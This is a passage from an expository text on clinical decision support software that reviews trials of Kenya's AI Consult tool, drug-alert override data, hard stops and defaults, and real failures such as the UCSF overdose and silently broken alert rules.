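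*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much Penda had to adjust its decision support. At first Penda ran the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

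Korom and colleagues then studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a sample of visits. After a month's settling-in period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

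These are large effects for decision support, but the measure behind them is not very reliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. They also based their ratings on written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping, especially in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

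The most useful result for the design of alerts is that showing clinicians the warnings made little difference at first. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, although only the AI group could see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached the clinicians, and showed each of them how they ranked against their colleagues, so much of the pressure to respond came from managers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month, which could be chance, to 13% afterwards.

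Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool, unlike the doctors in McDonald's trial. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but hardly changed in the other group. But the median visit took longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Patients' reports differed little between the groups. Only about four in ten answered a follow-up call eight days after the visit, and of those, 3.8% in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. An infant in the AI group died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks.

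The main outcome of a second trial was patients' health. Three Penda employees worked on both studies, but researchers from other institutions led the second. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

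The mix of clinics differed between the two groups, however, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic because decision support usually has smaller effects.

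They did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the written records, and they found no evidence that the tool had harmed anyone. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified only 28.4% of the time.

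In this sample, low uptake was a bigger problem than bad advice. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, but a more accurate model would not help much if clinicians treated its warnings the same way. It might still help with problems that GPT-4o failed to flag, which a review of red alerts cannot measure. Unlike in the earlier study, the clinicians received no extra incentives to respond.

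A trial of this size could also miss rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a sign she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such case cannot show that the tool improves care on average, but a few among 10,000 patients would barely change the overall failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events.

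### Why defaults are stronger than alerts

A default puts the software's choice into effect unless the clinician changes it, whereas her own order stands if she ignores an alert. For example, an order form can preselect the generic version of a drug, so that a doctor who wants the brand has to tick a box.

Suppose doctors are about to order drug A for 100 patients, 90 of whom would do better on drug B. The doctors pay attention to the software in 30 cases, chosen at random, and always judge those correctly. If the software shows an alert recommending B, the doctors switch 27 patients to it, all correctly. If the form preselects B instead, the same 27 patients get it, and so do the 70 whose doctors paid no attention. Of those 70, 63 are better off on B and seven would have been better off on A.

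The numbers are invented, but they show why a default can have a much larger effect without persuading anyone. They also show that a default works best when the preselected choice suits nearly everybody and a mistake is easy to correct. Generic drugs usually meet both conditions, but a preselected dose of a blood thinner would not, because the right dose varies between patients and a wrong one can cause a bleed before anyone notices.

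Effort, as well as inattention, can keep doctors from following alerts. A doctor who agrees with an alert may still have to cancel one order, find another and enter it while a patient waits. This fits Kwan and colleagues' analysis, in which systems did better when clinicians could carry out the advice from within the tool.

Hospitals can use the same principle to limit tests that continue out of habit. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule in a children's heart intensive care unit that restricted the scheduling of common blood tests to a 24-hour interval. The projected saving was $717,538 a year, with no increase in deaths or length of stay. The rule is a restriction rather than a pure default, but like a default it changes what happens when nobody thinks about the order. Safety data from a single unit are weak evidence about rare harms.

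### A nearly hard stop

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used software that blocked orders combining warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the dangerous pair from the earlier example. To override the block, clinicians had to certify that the patient needed both drugs, through a process the team had deliberately made inconvenient. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop".

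The trial ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the group with the block (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

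The university's review board stopped the trial early after four patients in the group with the block had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but the delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

If clinicians with the block had responded at the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired result. By this rough estimate, the block changed about 85 responses. It also caused four known delays, or one for every 21 changes. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 changes prevented a bleed, which the trial was far too small to measure. Most patients who take both drugs do not have a serious bleed, so the number was probably low.

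The measure of success was also flawed, because it recorded the desired response both when a doctor avoided a dangerous mistake and when she gave up on an order that her patient urgently needed. Without separate checks on patients, the delays would have looked like part of the block's success.

The review board had first rejected the study because it thought the block so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave the control group without it. Strom concluded that hospitals should test order-entry software as they test other treatments, because it can have side effects. After the trial, the hospitals' pharmacists called doctors who ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, in some cases for good reason, such as treatment for people with HIV.

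A call from a pharmacist is slower and less likely to stop the order, but the pharmacist can ask why the patient needs both drugs. The block applied equally to careless and necessary orders because it could not distinguish between them.

### More force, more expensive mistakes

The Penn block increased the desired response by 44 percentage points, while the average system in Kwan and colleagues' review increased recommended care by about six. These figures measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. Force also doesn't fully explain the effects, since a clear, useful instruction can do more than an intrusive message about a problem with no obvious solution. McDonald's printed reminders raised the response rate by 29 points without interrupting anyone, while the kidney pop-ups interrupted clinicians constantly and changed most kinds of care by a few points at most.

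Comparisons within a single setting are more convincing. At Penn, clinicians changed far more orders for the same two drugs after a block than after a warning. At Penda, clinicians resolved more red alerts once managers began coaching them and comparing their results. In both places, clinicians changed their behaviour more when the advice was harder to ignore.

Mistakes also become more harmful for the same reason. A bad suggestion that the clinician ignores wastes her time and perhaps makes her trust the software less, while a bad default or block affects the patient unless somebody intervenes. The kidney trial is a partial exception, because even an alert that only gives information may do harm if it prompts the wrong treatment.

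If AI Consult carried out its own advice, many more patients would get the right treatment, because the panel rated most of its red alerts as sound and clinicians often responded badly to them. But the software would also carry out its bad advice. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If 35% of them produced one red alert each, and 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, there would be almost 6,000 bad recommendations a year. At present a clinician can reject each of them. If the software acted on its own, somebody would have to find those 6,000 among 140,000 changes, ideally before the patients took their first dose.

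## What records of overridden alerts show

Order-entry systems log the alerts they show and how clinicians respond. These logs cover far more decisions than any trial, and each override marks a case in which a clinician disagreed with the software. Experts can review these cases to judge who was right, and researchers can use those judgments to estimate what would have happened if the software had enforced its advice.

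### How often clinicians override

Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the 17 papers that van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006). The main exception was serious overdose warnings, which doctors at one hospital overrode only about a quarter of the time. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range in 23 studies, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

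Expert reviewers judged from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Much of this spread comes from the type of alert. The figure was never below 63.4% for drug allergy alerts, but it ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Each research team also wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a team agreed closely, which shows that they applied their criteria consistently, but another team might have judged the same overrides differently.

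Two sets of records suggest that clinicians override fewer alerts when unimportant ones are removed. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts in one year at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 92.2% of them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where a committee had repeatedly revised the rules to remove unimportant warnings. Clinicians there still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts over three years. Hospital doctors in Medina and primary care clinicians in Boston differ in many other ways, so the revisions may not explain the whole gap.

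### Why good clinicians override

Suppose 1 order in 100 is dangerous, and the software flags 90% of dangerous orders and 10% of safe ones. Among 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe, so the software produces 90 true alerts and 990 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true, is 90 ÷ 1,080, or about 8%.

A clinician who accepted every true alert and overrode every false one would override 92% of alerts, the same rate as in Medina. A clinician who dismissed nearly every alert without reading it could also reach that rate, so the rate alone cannot show whether clinicians judged the alerts well or ignored them.

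In general, if *d* is the share of orders that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous orders that the software catches, and *f* the share of safe orders that it flags, then

positive predictive value = *d* × *s* ÷ (*d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *f*)

The table shows what happens to the 10,000 orders when the software improves in different ways.

| Dangerous orders caught | Safe orders flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
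|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Flagging fewer safe orders greatly reduces the share of alerts that are false, while catching every dangerous order barely changes it, because safe orders vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Yet developers often have stronger reasons to add warnings than to remove them, including fear of liability. The same arithmetic applies to any prompt that interrupts people mostly for harmless actions, such as an AI agent's requests for approval.

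The invented figures are close to some real ones. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant to the patient or concerned a problem the clinician was already dealing with.

Many false alerts have simple causes. At the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, doctors could override a "very severe" interaction alert only by typing a reason and confirming it with a password. They still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022). Half of the alerts concerned a combination of two blood thinners. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of an order, so it issued an alert even when a doctor was only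 switching a patient from one to the other. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides for this combination and found that the patient was actually on both drugs in 88 of them (1.1%).

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years at two hospitals in Riyadh. About 80% were for duplicate drugs. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up a 9 mg dose of warfarin could set off several alerts. The software produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered for inpatients. Doctors overrode 95.2% of all alerts, and two pharmacists judged 79.5% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. Worryingly, doctors did worst on new drug allergies, where the pharmacists approved of only 16 of 37 overrides. These alerts were a tiny fraction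 of the total and would have been easy to miss among the duplicates.

### If the software had enforced its advice

In the Harvard practices, clinicians overrode 60.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If the software had enforced its advice, it would have prevented an appropriate override in about 41% of alerts (60.2% × 68.2%), or roughly 10,000 times in three years, and an inappropriate one in another 19%. In the remaining 40%, it would have changed nothing because clinicians accepted the alert.

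Whether that is too many depends on how harmful each kind of error is. By the inequality that compares acting with advising, enforcing the alerts would have done less harm only if leaving a dangerous order in place was more than about twice as harmful as changing a sound one (41 ÷ 19). An interaction that can stop the heart easily meets this condition. In Leuven, the pharmacists saw a reason to step in after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 30, which is much harder to justify.

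The 41% is a rough estimate. Slight and colleagues sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. If these prescribers were more careless than their colleagues, the share of appropriate overrides across all prescribers was higher than 68.2%, and enforcement would have been wrong more often. If the share was 80%, for example, enforcement would have been wrong in 48% of alerts. The reviewers also classed overrides as inappropriate mainly by the combination of drugs, so they may have misclassified some that made sense for the particular patient.

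The estimate could also be too high, because many overrides were appropriate only if the clinician did something else, such as ordering a blood test or lowering the dose. The reviewers checked the charts for the 338 appropriate overrides and found that clinicians had taken the intended action in 214. If only those 214 count as right, enforcement would have been wrong in about 26% of alerts. But enforcement could still have been wrong in some of the other cases, since a patient who missed a blood test may still have needed both drugs.

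The Harvard system already enforced its advice with a hard stop for combinations that the committee considered life-threatening. The 24,849 alerts did not include those combinations, so the calculation applies to the next level down, where the danger is serious but doctors sometimes have good reason to accept it.

### What happens after the click

A log records that a doctor overrode an alert but usually not what she did next. In Medina, the most common reason for an override was that the doctor would monitor the patient (33%). This is often a good plan, because a test can show whether a risky combination of drugs is doing harm. But in the Harvard practices, clinicians promised monitoring for 121 appropriate overrides and carried it out for only 43 of them (35.5%).

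Heleen van der Sijs, a hospital pharmacist in Rotterdam, found much the same with combinations of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), reports that doctors overrode alerts about these combinations for 168 hospital patients, of whom only 33% had an electrocardiogram (ECG) within a month. Among the 49 patients with ECGs from before and after the override, 31% had developed a change that put them at risk of a fatal rhythm. Doctors may have tested sicker patients more often, so the share among the others was probably lower.

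The software's design was partly to blame. A doctor had to scroll down to find the recommendation for an ECG, and the system offered no way to order one. This suggests a middle course between advising and enforcing, in which the doctor still chooses the drugs and the software orders the ECG by default. An unnecessary ECG does little harm compared with losing a drug the patient needs.

The reasons doctors enter are poor evidence too. In Riyadh, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides. They typed an explanation for fewer than 1 in 200, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh". But a doctor who leaves no explanation may still have had a reason. In the Harvard sample, clinicians chose "other" without explaining it for 80 overrides, and the reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them.

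Accepted alerts are just as hard to interpret. A log records that the doctor cancelled an order, but not whether the replacement was better or whether the patient went without treatment, as happened after the hard stop at Penn. In a simulation by van der Sijs, residents entered orders in a noisy room under time pressure and then explained how they had dealt with the alerts. They handled 30% of the alerts incorrectly, and in some of these cases the action was right but the reasoning was wrong, so a log would have counted them as successes.

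Despite these problems, expert review of overrides does seem to identify real danger. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Counting potential events probably exaggerates the difference, because reviewers also use the risk of harm to decide whether an override is inappropriate.

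### What repetition does

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but the term covers two problems. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many uninformative alerts that they don't have time to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to a particular alert as they get used to it. Removing poor alerts should reduce overload, while desensitisation might call for changing how an alert looks.

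In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied alert fatigue in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, for example about vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders.

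The results support overload more than desensitisation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably already had the vaccine. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

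Doctors may override some repeated alerts because they have already considered and rejected the warning and have little reason to change their minds, rather than because of fatigue. In the New York records, clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) similarly reports that clinicians were far less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had taken the drug before (odds ratio 0.03).

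Repeats made up a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in New York, so suppressing them would remove much of the burden. The safest approach would be to show an alert again when something relevant has changed, such as the patient's kidney function or the dose, because the doctor's earlier decision may no longer be sound.

### Tiers of severity and fewer interruptions

One way to reduce the burden of alerts is to interrupt clinicians only for the more serious dangers. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that displayed them differently according to severity, and 10% at the hospital that displayed them all alike.

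Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at one hospital and 34% at the other. The 100% doesn't measure persuasion, because those alerts were hard stops. Clinicians at the first hospital also accepted more of the moderately severe alerts, 29% compared with 10%, which is better evidence. However, the study compared only two hospitals, and they may have differed in other ways.

Labelling alerts by severity is not enough to reduce overrides. When the hospital in Rotterdam added a description of the danger to the top of each interaction alert, overrides rose from 10.8 to 12.8 per 100 orders. They rose at every level of severity, although most doctors who answered a survey said the labels were useful. Van der Sijs could not tell whether doctors used the labels to dismiss alerts more quickly, or overrode more often and monitored the patients more carefully.

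Tiers also depend on knowing which interactions are severe. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compared the results of running the same 130 prescriptions through several commercial databases. One classed 343 interactions as major and another classed 64. A hospital that switched from the second to the first would have about five times as many top-tier alerts for the same patients.

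Interruptions can work well if they are rare and specific. According to *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), a single alert about bacterial sinusitis raised the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment from 7% to 30%. Before the alert went live, the software recorded when it would have appeared, so the patients before and after were similar. The median clinician responded in seven seconds. The study had no simultaneous control group, but other care for sinusitis changed little over the same period, so a general improvement in prescribing is a less likely explanation.

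An alert's timing also affects whether staff dismiss it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the resuscitation plan, which was not a priority at that moment. Staff typically dismissed such alerts at once.

Some hospitals show certain warnings only when a doctor presses a button to check the prescription. This avoids interrupting doctors, but they still get false alarms when they run the check. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most alerts in one such system were correct about the drugs in general, but many were irrelevant to the patient. Doctors may also skip the check, as Penda's clinicians often did.

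### Alerts fitted to the patient

Irrelevant alerts are common because basic systems check little more than the list of drugs. A warning about heart rhythm, for example, should also depend on the patient's age, sex, potassium level and latest ECG. The best evidence for tailoring alerts comes from Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for a trial in which units switched to alerts tailored to intensive care at randomly assigned times. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, gives the results for 9,887 patients. With only the highly relevant alerts left, staff gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and monitored more of the remaining ones properly. Patients also spent less time in intensive care. These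 results are stronger evidence than a change in override rates because they concern the treatment patients received.

Genetic information can make alerts still more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a painkiller from the group that includes ibuprofen to a patient whose genes slow its breakdown. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). The yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that doctors were becoming less responsive. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, 96% when the patient had not. Doctors can easily choose a different drug when starting treatment, but they have less reason to stop one that has caused no trouble.

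Narrowing an alert rule does not always improve it. After doctors complained about the heart rhythm alerts, the Dutch national drug database adopted a stricter rule for showing them. Van der Sijs tested it on the 49 patients with ECGs from before and after the override. The new rule would have produced 53% fewer alerts but identified only 47% of the patients at risk. It would have removed good and bad alerts in about equal proportion, as would switching off half of them at random. The hospital in Rotterdam decided not to use the new rule.

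### Pruning and learned filters

Alerts need regular review because drugs, guidelines and hospital routines change. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell modestly, from 93% to 86%, after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Even alerts that are often overridden can be hard to remove. Van der Sijs asked 24 doctors and pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden alerts the hospital could safely turn off for everyone, and no alert got more than 13 votes. Some feared that colleagues in other departments, particularly residents and surgeons, still needed the warnings.

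Hospitals may not collect the information they need to evaluate their alerts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), staff said their hospital considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of acceptance rates or patient outcomes. The hospital had become reluctant to add alerts but rarely changed or retired old ones. Regular checks need not take long. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital that used the reporting tools already in its record system to screen most of its interruptive alerts in one session, then corrected one whose performance had changed.

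Machine learning offers a way to filter alerts without writing an exception for every case. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a commercial system, MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rules, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times as likely to be clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions. The last figure is probably a rate per alert, in which case the total number of changes fell to about a twelfth. Many of the lost changes may have been needless, but some may have protected patients.

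At two academic medical centres in Boston, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid, and the existing software would have missed 68.2% of the problems MedAware flagged. So a learned system can catch problems that existing software misses as well as reduce irrelevant alerts. But a more powerful model does not necessarily produce fewer false alarms. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026), the model flagged significantly more interactions in intensive care patients than a standard reference program, with lower specificity. Some of the extra interactions may have been real, since the reference program was also imperfect.

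Overrides are an attractive source of training data because hospitals have millions of them. Earlier research mostly used them to evaluate alerts, but *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that clinical AI treat them as evidence of what clinicians prefer. Software trained this way may also learn clinicians' mistakes, a risk that *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) raises about filters trained on users' responses. In the Harvard sample, 158 of the 496 overrides were inappropriate, so a filter that learned to hide whatever clinicians had overridden would have hidden those warnings too. Developers can avoid this by training filters on overrides that experts have reviewed or on patients' later outcomes, but hospitals have far less of either than of unreviewed overrides.

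## Failures found in systems already in use

Trials and alert logs mostly cover software that ran as its designers intended. Hospitals have also reported cases in which software in daily use went wrong, or ran as designed and still did harm. Readers can learn from these reports how a failure happened and which check should have stopped it, but not how often such failures happen, because many are never discovered and nobody counts the times the same slip did no damage.

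### An overdose of 38½ tablets

In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy came to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and took one double-strength tablet of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole twice a day to prevent infections. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets in a single dose. Robert Wachter, the head of hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, and the blog Isegoria reprints his account of the order.

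Hospital policy required doctors to order by weight for children under 40 kg, and the boy weighed 38.6 kg. His doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, or 193 mg, but the tablet contained 160 mg. A second policy barred the pharmacist from approving an order that differed from the tablet's dose by more than 5%, so he texted the doctor to reorder 160 mg. She reopened the form, typed "160" and clicked "Accept". But for a child of this weight the form defaulted to milligrams per kilogram, so she had ordered 160 mg for each of his 38.6 kg, or 6,176 mg.

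The software showed the doctor and the pharmacist an alert about the new order, and both disregarded it. Alert fatigue is a likely reason. Pharmacists saw pop-ups on nearly half of about 350,000 orders a month, according to a passage from Wachter quoted in *The Overdose* (2015), an online discussion of the case. The pharmacist also expected to see 160. Staff checked the number but missed the unit, as Wachter explained in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015).

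The pharmacist's approval was the main barrier against such errors. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that no order could go directly from the doctor's signature to the nurse. A maximum dose would have added a second barrier, but UCSF had decided against setting such limits, according to an excerpt on the blog Slackfeed (2015).

After the approval, no step required anyone to judge the dose again. A $7 million robot accurately packed the tablets as ordered and sealed them in barcoded wrappers. The pharmacist told Wachter, in a passage reprinted by Rough Type, that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the machine was so accurate.

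*When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (GBH, 2016) describes a nurse who thought a boy's dose looked large. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the first tablet. The scanner confirmed the dose, so she put her doubts aside, an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong. The boy had a seizure but survived. The scan did not catch the mistake because it only compared the package with the order, which was itself wrong.

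Automating the rounding step would probably have prevented the overdose. The doctor had already chosen the right drug and a suitable dose, and only had to round 193 mg to one tablet. Software could have done that within fixed limits, and nobody would have had to retype the order. A hard stop for a dose 39 times too high would also have worked. Automating the last step, giving the patient the tablets, would have been a bad idea because a machine that gave out whatever the pharmacist approved would have given this boy the same tablets. In other cases, it would remove a nurse who might have questioned the order.

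An alert and a human check also failed together in a fatal case reported by the Patient Safety Authority, a Pennsylvania agency. Someone in a pharmacy took a paralysing drug from the refrigerator instead of the drug stored next to it. Staff overrode the software's wrong-drug alert, and the pharmacist who made the final check missed the error. Two cases are too few to estimate how often both safeguards fail together. UCSF handled about 4.2 million orders a year, and Wachter's account cannot show how many others had the wrong unit and were caught in time, or were wrong by too little for anyone to notice.

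### Order entry that misled or delayed doctors

In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) identified 22 ways in which a teaching hospital's order entry system made mistakes more likely. They surveyed, interviewed and observed junior doctors at the hospital. In studies published by then, researchers had credited order entry with cutting medication errors by up to 81%.

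One error came from a screen that listed the tablet sizes the pharmacy had in stock. Doctors mistook these sizes for recommended doses, so if the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg and the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, a patient might get only 10 mg. Another error occurred when doctors changed a dose, because they had to enter the new order and cancel the old one separately. If a doctor forgot to cancel the old order, the patient stayed on both doses. In both cases, the system lacked a screen that would have shown the doctor the mistake.

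American Medical News (2005) reported critics' replies that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at only one site. That limits how far the list of 22 applies elsewhere. But the UCSF overdose, eight years later in a modern commercial system, also began when a doctor misunderstood a number on the screen. The more serious limitation is that Koppel and colleagues did not compare the software with paper, so they could not show whether it caused more errors than it prevented.

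Pittsburgh's children's hospital installed a commercial order-entry system over six days, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) examined deaths among children transferred there for specialised care. The death rate rose from 2.8% (39 of 1,394) in the 13 months before the change to 6.6% (36 of 548) in the five months after it. At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died.

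The suspected cause was delay. Staff had previously been able to write orders for a critically ill child before the child arrived, but now they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. Carr and First (2014) explain in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* that entering orders also took doctors away from the patient, and that the hospital had moved drugs from the bedside to the central pharmacy. The hospital had dismantled the emergency routine that served as a safeguard without putting an equally fast one in its place.

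The Pittsburgh study had no control group, and its five months of data cannot show whether the software, the season or the move of the drugs caused the increase in deaths. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no change in deaths in a Seattle children's intensive care unit in the 13 months after order entry began. The Seattle hospital had learned from the earlier problems. It prepared standard sets of orders, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and emphasised that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face. The contrast suggests that how Pittsburgh introduced the software mattered more than order entry itself, although some of Pittsburgh's increase may have had other causes.

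The Pittsburgh example is the strongest argument here for letting software act. If the system had released a standard set of emergency drugs as soon as the hospital accepted a transfer, staff could have treated the child on arrival. Requiring a person to enter and sign every order takes time, and for a child in shock the delay can be a greater risk than a wrong order.

### Rules that broke without anyone noticing

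In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. He opened the records of test patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, for more than a year. Amiodarone often disturbs the thyroid, so the software should have suggested a thyroid test, but no alert appeared.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. The alert's rule still checked for 40, so alerts continued for patients already on amiodarone, who kept the old code. New patients had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so no alerts were missed in the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as existing patients stopped the drug and new ones started it. The fault lasted more than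 three years and took a day to repair.

The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. They estimated the size of each malfunction by comparing the actual number of alerts with the number expected from normal periods.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years |
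| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added incomplete conditions about sex and smoking | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade interfered with the reminder code | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | A separate drug classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

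The number of patients affected was much smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

The faults that removed alerts lasted for years, while those that added alerts lasted days or weeks. Clinicians complained at once when the upgrade produced reminders to order a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. Nobody complained about the missing reminders for lead tests, since a doctor has no reason to notice a reminder that doesn't appear. After each change, staff tested the rule they had meant to edit but not the others, so testing missed the faults. The change log had no entry for the lead rule and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

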